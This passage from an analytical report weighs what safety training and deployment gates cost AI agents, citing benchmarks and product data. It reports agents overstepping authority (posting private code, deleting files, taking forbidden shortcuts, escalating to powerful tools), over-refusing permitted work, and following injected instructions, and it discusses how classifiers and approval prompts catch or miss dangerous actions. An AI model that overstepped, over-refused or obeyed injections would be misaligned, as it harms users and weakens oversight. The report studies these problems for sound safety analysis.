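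Human help is a more serious problem. People confirmed a plan or chose the right client in 8 of the 25 restricted runs, but gave no help in the unrestricted ones. Kolluri and colleagues describe the same mismatch in the opposite direction. Without help, the restricted agent completed between 15 and 17 tasks, depending on whether its two failures were among the runs with help, and the unrestricted agent completed 17. The restricted agent's advantage in completed tasks therefore disappears when only tasks completed without help are counted, though its advantage in safety remains.

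Some details of the set-up also affect the count. All the multi-step workflows failed when the software confirmed them automatically within ten milliseconds. Sohail and Haider think that a pause for review helps the agent work in an orderly way, but the application was built around that pause, so skipping it may simply have broken the workflow. The restricted system also gave clearer error messages, which an unrestricted system could give too. When a message listed an email address and phone number as missing, the model requested them. In the unrestricted system, the model got only a general failure message, guessed values until one attempt succeeded, and received credit for completing the task.

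The study does support the narrower conclusion that an agent that asks about ambiguous requests does better than one that guesses. This is one way a restriction can help a planner that makes mistakes.

A restriction can also help by protecting one agent from another. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) gave two copies of a model one security incident each to resolve before a deadline, and both needed the same limited slot. Each copy could technically alter the other's incident but was assigned only its own, and the reward encouraged them to compete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and both agents finished in 16. When a hard rule blocked any action on the other agent's incident, both finished in all 40 runs. With DeepSeek V3.2, the rule raised the number of runs in which both finished from 21 to 40.

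The cost is negative if V is the number of runs in which both agents finish, but the rule takes a useful move away from an agent whose only goal is to beat its rival. The benefit also depends on how the model behaves without the rule. Kanchi found that two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs, so the rule would have prevented nothing in those tests.

### The price in time and money

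A restriction can also slow an agent down. Kanchi compared the hard rule with a gate in which a smaller model judged each action before it ran. The hard rule only looked up who owned the incident, so it needed no model calls and added no delay. The judge made 10 to 30 calls per run at a median of 0.82 seconds each, which added roughly 8 to 25 seconds and cost about a cent or less per run. By the study's main definition, the judge never blocked a legitimate action.

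The hard rule had so little downside because the simulation included a complete and unambiguous list of who owned what. Rules that depend on the meaning of a request, like those in SkillScope, need a model to interpret the request.

More sophisticated restrictions can also be more expensive to run. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-4o, the average cost per task was 0.4 cents with plain information-flow control, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with PRUDENTIA. With o4-mini, the same tasks took 2.6 turns with plain information-flow control and 7.9 with PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA reduces the need for human approvals partly by using more computing, although Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to make it efficient. In the client-records study, the safety layers added about 1.5 seconds to routine actions that took 4.5 seconds without them.

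How the agent reacts to a refusal can affect running time more than the check itself does. Pan and colleagues found that the models processed 24.7% more text on average with the check in place, but running time did not always increase. Codex's average time rose from 190 seconds per run to 365, partly because it made a new plan after each refusal. Claude Code tended to stop, and its average time fell from 338 seconds to 193. Some of that saving came from avoiding work that should not have been done. In one case, an unguarded agent spent almost 20 minutes inventing a project history, following an injected instruction, while the guarded agent reported within 80 seconds that the task was impossible.

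### Long tasks and real approvers

All of these tasks are short by the standards of current agents. The AgentDojo agents averaged between 2 and 12 turns per task, and the WASP agents fewer than 9. Small error rates in a gate would matter much more in longer tasks. If a gate wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate actions and the agent couldn't recover from a block, about 10% of ten-action tasks would fail, compared with 87% of two-hundred-action tasks. Agents often recover, so the real failure rates should be lower, but experiments with short tasks can't show by how much.

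Long tasks also make it harder to choose *k*. TCR@1 does not distinguish one approval in a five-turn task from one in a day's work, though they place very different demands on a person. For long tasks, approvals per hour of work would probably be more informative.

The approvers are even less realistic than the tasks. In most of these experiments, software granted the approvals or the researchers assumed them. The main exception is the client-records study, which involved people in eight runs. Real approvers can refuse a legitimate action or approve a harmful one. Kolluri and colleagues note that frequent requests can also lead people to approve without careful thought.

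Above all, task completion rates don't reflect how long real approvers take to answer. With GPT-5, the basic agent on AgentDojo completed 35.1% of tasks without approvals, 63.2% with at most one per task and 72.3% with no limit. Allowing one approval per task therefore recovered about three quarters of the drop in completion, but this calculation leaves out any time spent waiting for the answer.

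## How the two costs affect each other

The training tax depends partly on the deployment architecture. An agent loop can turn a small tax into a large one, because a model that acts thirty times has thirty chances to fail. Training and restrictions can also substitute for each other. A model that reliably stays within its authority needs fewer gates, and an agent behind firm gates may need less safety training.

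### Losses that compound over steps

Suppose safety training lowers a model's chance of getting a step right from 99% to 97%. On a one-step task, the training tax is 2 percentage points. If a task has *n* steps and all must succeed, a model with a per-step success rate of *p* has a completion rate of *p*ⁿ. For 30 steps, the completion rate falls from 0.99³⁰, about 74%, to 0.97³⁰, about 40%, so the tax is 34 points.

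At these success rates, the tax grows with task length until it peaks at about 39 points for tasks of 54 steps. By 200 steps it has fallen to 13 points, because the base model completes only 13% of such tasks. A small tax on very long tasks may just mean that neither model can do them.

The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that one failure ruins the task. If failures are not independent, the result can be very different. For example, if safety training makes the model refuse 2% of tasks outright and changes nothing else, the success rate on a one-step test still drops from 99% to 97%, but completion of 30-step tasks falls only from 74% to 72.5%.

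Recovery matters just as much. If the model can retry a failed step once, and the retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, safety training lowers completion of 30-step tasks only from 99.7% to 97.3%. If the retry always fails in the same way as the first attempt, the tax is 34 points again, although a one-step test would give the same result in both cases.

Wrongly blocked actions also compound. On 30-step tasks, the earlier example of a gate that blocks 1% of legitimate actions, with no recovery, lowers the base model's completion rate from 74% to 55% and the safety-trained model's from 40% to 30%. The architectural cost is 19 points for the base model and 10 for the safety-trained model, although the gate blocks the same share of actions, because the gate can't ruin a task that the model would have failed anyway. The gate removes 26% of completed tasks in both cases, so an interaction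 measured in points doesn't always mean that training changed how the model responds to the gate.

### Defense training in an agent loop

*The Autonomy Tax* provides the most direct evidence on what safety training does to a model that acts repeatedly. Li and Zhao ran small Llama and Mistral models, with and without training against prompt injection, on 97 AgentDojo tasks. One kind of training, StruQ, teaches a model to use markers in the text to separate instructions from data. Another, SecAlign, uses DPO to make a model prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. Meta has released its own version of SecAlign.

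| Model | Training | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

"None" means no training against injection, since all of these models had already learned to follow instructions.

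SecAlign damaged the first action of both models almost equally, but the Llama model went on to complete 64% of its tasks, while the Mistral model completed one of 97. The models differed in how often they recovered. In one example, the Mistral model correctly checked a user's bank balance, then refused nine times in a row to make the transfer the user had asked for. Steps that fail like this are far from independent, and retrying them only uses up the budget.

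The Llama model trained with StruQ shows the opposite pattern. It began only 23% of tasks with a valid action but completed 80%, so it must have recovered from an invalid first action in more than half of all tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that a model that fails early keeps failing in the same way.

Part of the explanation may be a loose definition of completion. The paper defines a completed task as one that ends with the correct result, but according to its appendix, the agent framework also counts a wrong final answer as completion. Completions and time-outs add up to about 100% for every model, with no separate share for tasks that ended with a wrong answer. Llama-3-8B's 86.6% is also well above the 72.3% that Kolluri and colleagues measured for GPT-5 on AgentDojo. The completion rate may therefore show only how often a model finished within ten steps.

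The ten-step limit also affects the result. The Llama model trained with SecAlign took 7.8 steps on average, compared with 5.3 for the untrained one, and might have finished some of the tasks it timed out on if it had been allowed more steps. The tasks weren't entirely benign either, because the researchers added an attack-like phrase to the tool's output with 30% probability at each step, and the training was meant to make the model somewhat warier. But these phrases can't explain the failures on the first action, which came before any tool output.

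Li and Zhao compared Meta's version, which is built on Llama-3.1-8B, with the older Llama-3-8B, so its one-point loss isn't a training tax. The loss also amounts to only one task. When they labeled tool outputs as untrusted input, the format Meta's training expects, the same weights completed 89.7% of tasks. Training against injection apparently need not do much damage, and a model trained for a particular message format should be tested in that format.

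The other losses are too large to be due to chance. After SecAlign training, the Llama model completed 22 fewer tasks and the Mistral model 48 fewer. But these models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so there is little reason to expect losses of the same size in current models.

### Trained caution depends on the deployment

Resisting injected instructions is a narrow skill. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies agents that receive mostly legitimate requests with hidden risks. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness. Plaut used DPO to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on both in sequence (in each order), and on both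 at once.

No order of training produced an agent that was both safe and helpful. Across all the runs, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. About 84% of the gain from safety training remained after later helpfulness training, but later safety training removed nearly all of the gain from helpfulness training.

This finding applies to the training method, not to agents in general. GPT-5, whose runs were included in the training data, did better than Llama 3.1 8B on both helpfulness (2.49 versus 2.25) and safety (2.62 versus 1.39). Plaut tried only DPO, and had much less data for training on both goals at once than for either alone.

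One of Plaut's examples suggests that the test setup produced some of the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. A user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying how much. Before safety training, a Qwen model guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and entered it in the patient's records, which scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After training, it asked for the dose, which scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. The run ended there because nobody was available to answer, but in a clinic a doctor could reply and the agent could finish the task. The training tax would then be close to zero for an agent that may ask one question per task, but substantial for one that has to work alone.

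The set-up also affects how often a model refuses. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful and harmless tasks in two versions, one where the model had to choose among 53 tools and one where the researchers supplied the right tool at each step. Qwen3-235B-Thinking refused 27% of the harmful tasks when it chose its own tools and 70% when the researchers supplied them. For GPT-5, the figure rose from 78% to 91%, but its refusals of harmless tasks also rose, from 5 to 11 out of 60. Supplying the tools therefore made trained refusal more effective but, for GPT-5, also increased the alignment tax.

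### Can trained restraint replace gates?

Gates exist because an agent might do something nobody authorized. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that respond to a harmless request by deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings the user never mentioned. If training made such behavior rare enough, a company could remove some gates and reduce its architectural safety cost.

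Several benchmarks measure how far current agents are from that point. The best known figure, 19.2%, comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers turned 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions into 286 tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error with the help of a forum, and the agent posts the user's private code there. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. They deliberately left the unauthorized actions technically possible.

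The rate at which agents overstepped ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than in response to malicious instructions (17.6%), so training against prompt injection would leave much of the problem unsolved.

The paper concludes that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That overstates the risk, because every task recreates or varies a situation in which some agent had overstepped. The figure is too low in another respect, because it counts only the unauthorized actions the researchers had listed in advance for each task.

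Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. Forcing an agent to ask might not have the same effect, because the runs in which an agent chose to ask may differ in other ways. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the simulated user most often, in 46% of runs, and still completed about 95% of its tasks, which suggests that asking need not reduce performance much when somebody answers.

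Agents overstep more often when a forbidden shortcut is more attractive. For *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks that each have a laborious permitted route and an attractive forbidden shortcut. The most capable models of the 13 tested took a forbidden step in 43–61% of runs, although 86% of the analyzed tasks had been completed without one in at least one run. The researchers describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in normal use. Some low rates were misleading. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs, but it completed only 27% of tasks, and an agent that does little has few chances to overstep.

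General safety training doesn't reliably stop agents from using more powerful tools than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a choice between tools with narrow and broad powers, any of which could do the task. They tested two models before and after the models were trained to refuse harmful requests. Ministral-8B's harm score fell from 67.4 to 10.5, but the share of scenarios in which it used an unnecessarily powerful tool fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, that share rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A developer could therefore incur a training tax for this kind of safety and still need every gate.

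Training aimed directly at the use of overly powerful tools worked better. It reduced Qwen3-8B's use of them from 64.9% to 27.0% and lowered its scores on general knowledge and mathematics by less than a point. Qwen3-4B improved less and lost three points on a test of tool selection.

Yang and colleagues also found that agents turn to more powerful tools after narrow ones fail. In tests where the narrow tools failed with simulated connection errors, GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A gate's rejection might provoke the same escalation if the agent treats it as another technical failure, which would be a reason to make rejections explicit.

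Tu and Tu (2026) make the strongest case for trained restraint in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on 1,500 tasks, with a penalty for using more authority than a task needs. On 500 other tasks, the share of runs that succeeded without exceeding that authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, and the share that succeeded but exceeded it fell from 4.6% to 0.8%.

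Most of the 34-point gain, which looks like a large negative tax, came from completing more tasks, and only about 4 points could have come from restraint. The training tasks resembled the test tasks, so ordinary practice may explain much of the improvement. Training a second copy on the same tasks without the penalty would show how much. Tu and Tu reported the full results for the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run scored 97.6% and the other two about 86%.

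They then tested the model on the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, with and without a prompt that explained the rules about privilege. The table shows how often each version used an unnecessarily powerful tool:

| Weights | Default prompt | Prompt with privilege rules | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.2% | 41.2% | 4.0 |
| After training | 45.0% | 37.9% | 7.2 |
| After 400 more training tasks | 38.1% | 26.7% | 11.4 |

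The first round of training had no effect on these unfamiliar tasks unless the prompt also stated the rules. Each round made the rules more effective, so in these tasks training complemented the rules rather than replacing them. On tasks like those used in training, the model hardly needed the rules, and its rate of safe success was 97.6% without them. How far training can replace a restriction may therefore depend on how closely the work resembles the training.

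Even the best of these results would not justify removing every gate. If a model oversteps in 0.8% of tasks and the tasks are independent, it has a 55% chance of overstepping at least once in a hundred tasks. That may be acceptable for edits the user can undo. Because their training can't guarantee anything, Tu and Tu recommend using it alongside gates and sandboxes.

### Can gates replace safety training?

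In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), Li and Zhao argue for relying on gates instead. They write that training a model to refuse works for harmful text because the harm is in the text itself. But the safety of an action depends on what the user authorized, so the same command to delete user 7731 may be proper or disastrous. An action *a* is safe only if the authority it uses, auth(*a*), lies within the authority the user granted, *A*. Li and Zhao argue that *A* doesn't appear in the text the model reads, so training can't teach the model to respect it.

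Their alternative is a program outside the model that has access to *A* and checks every action against it. Developers could then stop training the model against injection and recover the performance lost to that training. In this report's terms, they would replace a training tax with an architectural cost.

A strict gate can stop unauthorized actions whatever the model tries to do. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) reports an experiment that replayed out-of-scope requests from five small models against different authorization systems. When permissions were limited to the task, no harmful request got through, and more elaborate checks added no protection. But this result covers only harm that the permissions exclude, so an agent allowed to send email could still send a foolish one.

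The claim that training can't work is much weaker, because developers can show the model what it is allowed to do. For example, in *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues fine-tune a model to work through the relevant permissions in writing before it answers or acts. A gate needs a written *A* to check against, and anyone who can write *A* down for the gate can usually put it in the model's input too.

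*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether models can use such information. Its agents handle business requests that are permitted in one version of a task and forbidden in the other. The agent has to look up the deciding fact in a company record, and in some tasks reading the wrong record too early is itself a violation. On 12 tasks of that kind, four models succeeded in 31–86% of cases. With a checklist of what to verify, which didn't reveal how the checks would turn out, all four succeeded in at least 97%. The models were able to apply the rules, but without the checklist they often failed to do so in time.

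Li and Zhao's argument is stronger for prompt injection. An attacker who writes a false permission into an email may fool the model, but not a gate that takes its permissions from a separate source. Their further claim, that training against injection makes models less secure than no training, rests on attacks from *The Autonomy Tax*. Of the 289 attacks in that test, 160 were included because a base model refused them and a defended model did not. This selection could account for nearly all of the 45- to 56-point drop in refusals they report for the Llama models.

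DeputyBench also gives some idea of what a developer might gain by pairing a firm gate with a less cautious model. On its main set of 100 tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon handled both versions of a task correctly about equally often, 59.8% and 59.3% of the time. Astra refused or deferred 32% of legitimate requests. Neon refused only 7%, but it opened protected records too early in 34% of the forbidden cases, though it then always declined to carry out the forbidden request. If a software gate had blocked such early reads and nothing else had changed, Neon would have scored 92.7% and Astra 64.8%.

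That calculation assumes Neon would continue working sensibly after a blocked read, which nobody tested. Neon and Astra are also different models, and the experiment doesn't show that safety training caused Astra's refusals.

### What a full comparison would need

Several of these studies vary both the weights and the architecture. Zhang and colleagues ran every model in every harness and found that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 19% in the third. Cao and colleagues ran four models in three agent frameworks. One framework, which plans before acting, reduced overstepping, but far fewer of its runs completed the task without a violation. Both studies vary the weights by switching models, so their results can't isolate the effect of safety training.

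Tu and Tu come closest to filling in the two-by-two table, because they tested one model before and after training under several prompts. But a model can ignore a prompt. Li and Zhao compared weights before and after training without restricting the agent, and the experiments on information-flow control restricted agents without changing their weights.

The missing experiment would test one current model before and after safety training, with and without an enforced gate. It would record completed tasks, violations and requests for human help in all four combinations, using tasks long enough for failures to compound. It would need many runs because the interaction is a difference between two differences. If about 70% of runs succeed and the runs are independent, measuring the interaction to within 4 percentage points takes roughly 2,100 runs per combination. With AgentDojo's 97 tasks, researchers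 would have to run each task about 22 times per combination.

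## What restrictions cost in products people use

Most of the experiments so far left out how people respond to a restriction. Many users of coding agents approve nearly every permission request or turn the requests off, so in practice a restriction may have only some of its expected drawbacks and provide only some of its expected protection. The fullest data come from Anthropic's August 7 report, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which compares three ways of deciding whether an agent's action may run.

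### A person, a classifier or nobody

In Claude Code's manual mode, a person approves each action that needs permission. In bypass mode, every action runs without approval. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve actions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans starting August 14. On October 22, it announced that most of its Claude apps would get the same default on these plans the following week, and that it would email administrators at larger companies before the change reached them.

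Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the classifier. Actions that couldn't change anything, such as reading a file, ran without a check, as did edits inside the project folder. The classifier checked everything else. It received the user's messages and the action the agent was attempting, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved. A fast first pass flagged suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasoned about those.

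On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier's first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and both passes together blocked 0.4%. At the 0.4% rate, an agent that takes 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. Most of these blocks cause little disruption, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

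That version also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user authorized. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a big improvement for people who had been bypassing all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

### What users do with approval prompts

Few people seem to review permission prompts carefully. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve most of them too. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. But people can reject a plan because they want something different, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgment.

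The settings users choose are stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have at some point used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover every command that starts a Python or Node program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on.

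Developers reported similar habits to Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approvals defeat the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Still, 76.6% said they check more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges.

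OpenAI has seen the same behavior among its own staff. Besides the broad "python" rules mentioned earlier, Trębacz and colleagues found a configuration file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with all checks off. They argue that approval prompts can make a system less secure by leading people to choose settings like these. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effect clear. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine but permits whatever the script contains. The reports cover only accidents, so they don't show how often unreviewed actions cause harm.

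Because users can turn approvals off, it is hard to measure how much approvals slow people down. The people they slow down most have the strongest reason to turn them off, which leaves manual mode to people who mind them less or approve without reading. Mandatory approvals would probably slow people down more than manual mode appears to now. They wouldn't necessarily protect more, because employees could still approve without reading.

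### How well people catch dangerous commands

To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who were told they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

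The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, so adding these reviewers would have raised the classifier's success rate by about half a percentage point. Requiring human approval as well would therefore have added the full delay of human review but almost no protection.

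Human testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, stopping about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reviews older findings that fit it, showing that few people read the permission screens of phone apps. But Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If testers who click quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt before seeing it, some of the fall would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

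Developers would probably catch more at work than the testers did. The testers weren't using their own code, had nothing to lose and knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. The report also gives no count of harmless commands that the testers or the classifier stopped during the test, and a gate that blocks everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. The 0.4% from the earlier version suggests the classifier doesn't block everything.

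People did much better in an independent study with fewer and clearer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language. The results for two of the groups were:

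| | A person decides every action | A model approves some actions and sends the rest to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Required actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 |
| Total time spent on approvals | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |

People who decided everything stopped more than half of the unrequested actions, but they also refused about 6% of the actions the task required. Those refusals are an architectural cost because they reduce the work completed, and experiments that assume automatic approval can't detect them. A third group set rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions when asked. The share of unrequested actions they stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's.

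The difference between 59.6% and 13.6% may come partly from how often something was wrong. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study went too far, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so a guard that prompts the reviewer five times may protect better than one that does so three hundred times. Yan's results don't confirm this, because the group with 10 prompts did no better than the group with 18. However, neither number is high enough to tire anyone.

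Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, and a model graded the harm in each one. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes work on production systems, so people may use manual mode more often for work in which such harm is possible. The experiment doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence.

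### How much protection the gate adds

How much protection a gate adds depends on the model. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. In bypass mode, which has no gate, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, or about two attacks in 2,160 if each model faced the full set. The models themselves therefore provided almost all of the resistance in this test. The gate mattered far more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against which attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode.

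The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that a classifier does better than people who click through permission prompts. But he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing, and doesn't see how a classifier could recognize that as an attack. He prefers to restrict the agent's scope by keeping dangerous data and tools out of its reach.

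### Do approvals cost a fifth of the output?

Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, users of auto mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or sets of code changes that developers submit for review). If auto mode caused the whole difference, returning to manual approval would cut their pull requests by a fifth. This is weak evidence, but it is the closest thing to a field estimate of how much manual approval reduces developers' output.

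Anthropic, which sells the product, gives the figure in one sentence, without a method or a margin of error. It doesn't state whether it compared adopters with other users or with themselves before they switched. Adopters chose the mode, and people who want an agent to work alone for hours may produce more code anyway. But if the comparison group includes users who had already approved most commands in advance, the figure understates how much approving every action reduces output.

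The time spent answering prompts can't easily explain the difference. Yan's participants took about 8 seconds per decision. At that speed, a developer who answers 200 prompts a day spends 26 minutes on them, or about 5% of an eight-hour day. Most of a 25% gain would have to come from elsewhere, such as fewer interruptions to the developer's concentration or less time in which agents sit idle until somebody notices a prompt. Anthropic mentions that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, has agents work overnight in auto mode and return finished pull requests by morning. In manual mode, such an agent could sit idle all night after its first prompt.

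*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) helps judge both problems, self-selection and the use of pull requests as a measure. The researchers studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with one who never did but had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. As a check, they did the same for Docker, a software-packaging tool unrelated to AI. Docker adopters' commits (recorded code changes) rose by about 23% and stayed at that level. Docker may itself increase output, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on how much adopters' enthusiasm could inflate their results, and Anthropic's 25% is only slightly above it.

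The AI tools had much bigger effects, but these shrank on the way from written code to released software. Across successive generations of tools, commits rose by a total of 180% and releases by 30%. For people who adopted Claude Code, the increases after 21 to 30 weeks were:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 981% |
| Commits | 199% |
| Pull requests | 146% |
| Projects worked on | 49% |
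| Releases | 29% |

If the extra pull requests from auto mode led to releases in the same proportion as in the study by Demirer and colleagues, 25% more pull requests would mean about 5% more releases. This estimate is rough, because adopting an agent is a much larger change than removing its approval prompts, and the study leaves out most internal company software, which Anthropic's business customers are likely to write. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increase in releases to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and managing releases, and this explanation probably applies to auto mode too. An agent that no longer waits for approvals delivers more code to the same reviewers. The architectural cost of approvals may therefore be large when measured in pull requests but small when measured in released software, because later stages were already limiting output.

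OpenAI has published no comparable estimate. Trębacz and colleagues write of "large productivity costs" from approvals without measuring them, but they do report how many interruptions a reviewing model, Auto-review, removes. Of the 720 actions in their snapshot that would have needed a person's review, Auto-review approved 713 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer route after 4 of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Most actions had run without any review because the sandbox limited their scope. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states the principle behind this design, which is to let low-risk actions run freely inside fixed boundaries and stop riskier ones for review.

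The reviewing model also costs money, because auto mode uses a few extra tokens for each action it checks. In August, Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for these tokens, so it now bears that part of the cost.

### Needless refusals in system cards

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contain some evidence on both architectural safety cost and the alignment tax. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is unusually helpful because the two products, like their predecessors, differ only in their safeguards. Any gap between their scores is therefore an architectural safety cost.

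In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points to a gap in Anthropic's own benchmark table. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because safeguards against cyberattacks interfered with unrelated tasks. On cybersecurity tests, Fable loses nearly all its advantage over the older Claude Opus 4.8, because classifiers consistently send those requests to the older model. Anthropic therefore considers Fable 5.1 no better than Opus 4.8 at such work.

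How much users lose on average therefore depends heavily on what they use the model for. When the previous version launched in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 handed about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, to the older model in tests by the company Artificial Analysis. Vals AI, another testing company, found that the safeguards stopped almost every biology and cybersecurity question. It published one set of scores that counted the older model's answers and another that treated each refusal as a failure. The first set better reflects what users lose, since a weaker answer is usually more useful than none.

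Without the extra safeguards, the model behind Fable 5.1 "rarely over-refused" harmless requests on sensitive topics, and Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates for Fable 5 as well. Most of the needless blocking in these two products therefore seems to come from the deployment architecture rather than the model weights. Strong classifiers may be replacing trained caution. The newer model also gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

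In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. This looks like an alignment tax from safety training, but the two models differ in other ways too, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the change that training caused.

Refusals are only one part of the training tax. Safety training may also make a model worse at programming, even if the model answers every harmless question, and counting refusals would miss that loss. Anthropic could measure it more directly than outsiders can, because it keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the safeguards. Running the usual capability tests on a helpful-only version and the released weights, in the same deployment architecture, would give a reasonable estimate of the tax for a current product.

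## Which cost each restriction proposal would impose

Unlike Anthropic, a lawmaker who wants to limit AI autonomy has to rely on other people's experiments. Which experiments are relevant depends on what the limit changes, and a proposal's name often doesn't make that clear. Microsoft wrote its draft code of conduct to guide training, although it reads like a list of restrictions. Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" is a new kind of model, but one of its uses is as an ordinary gate that blocks another AI's unsafe actions.

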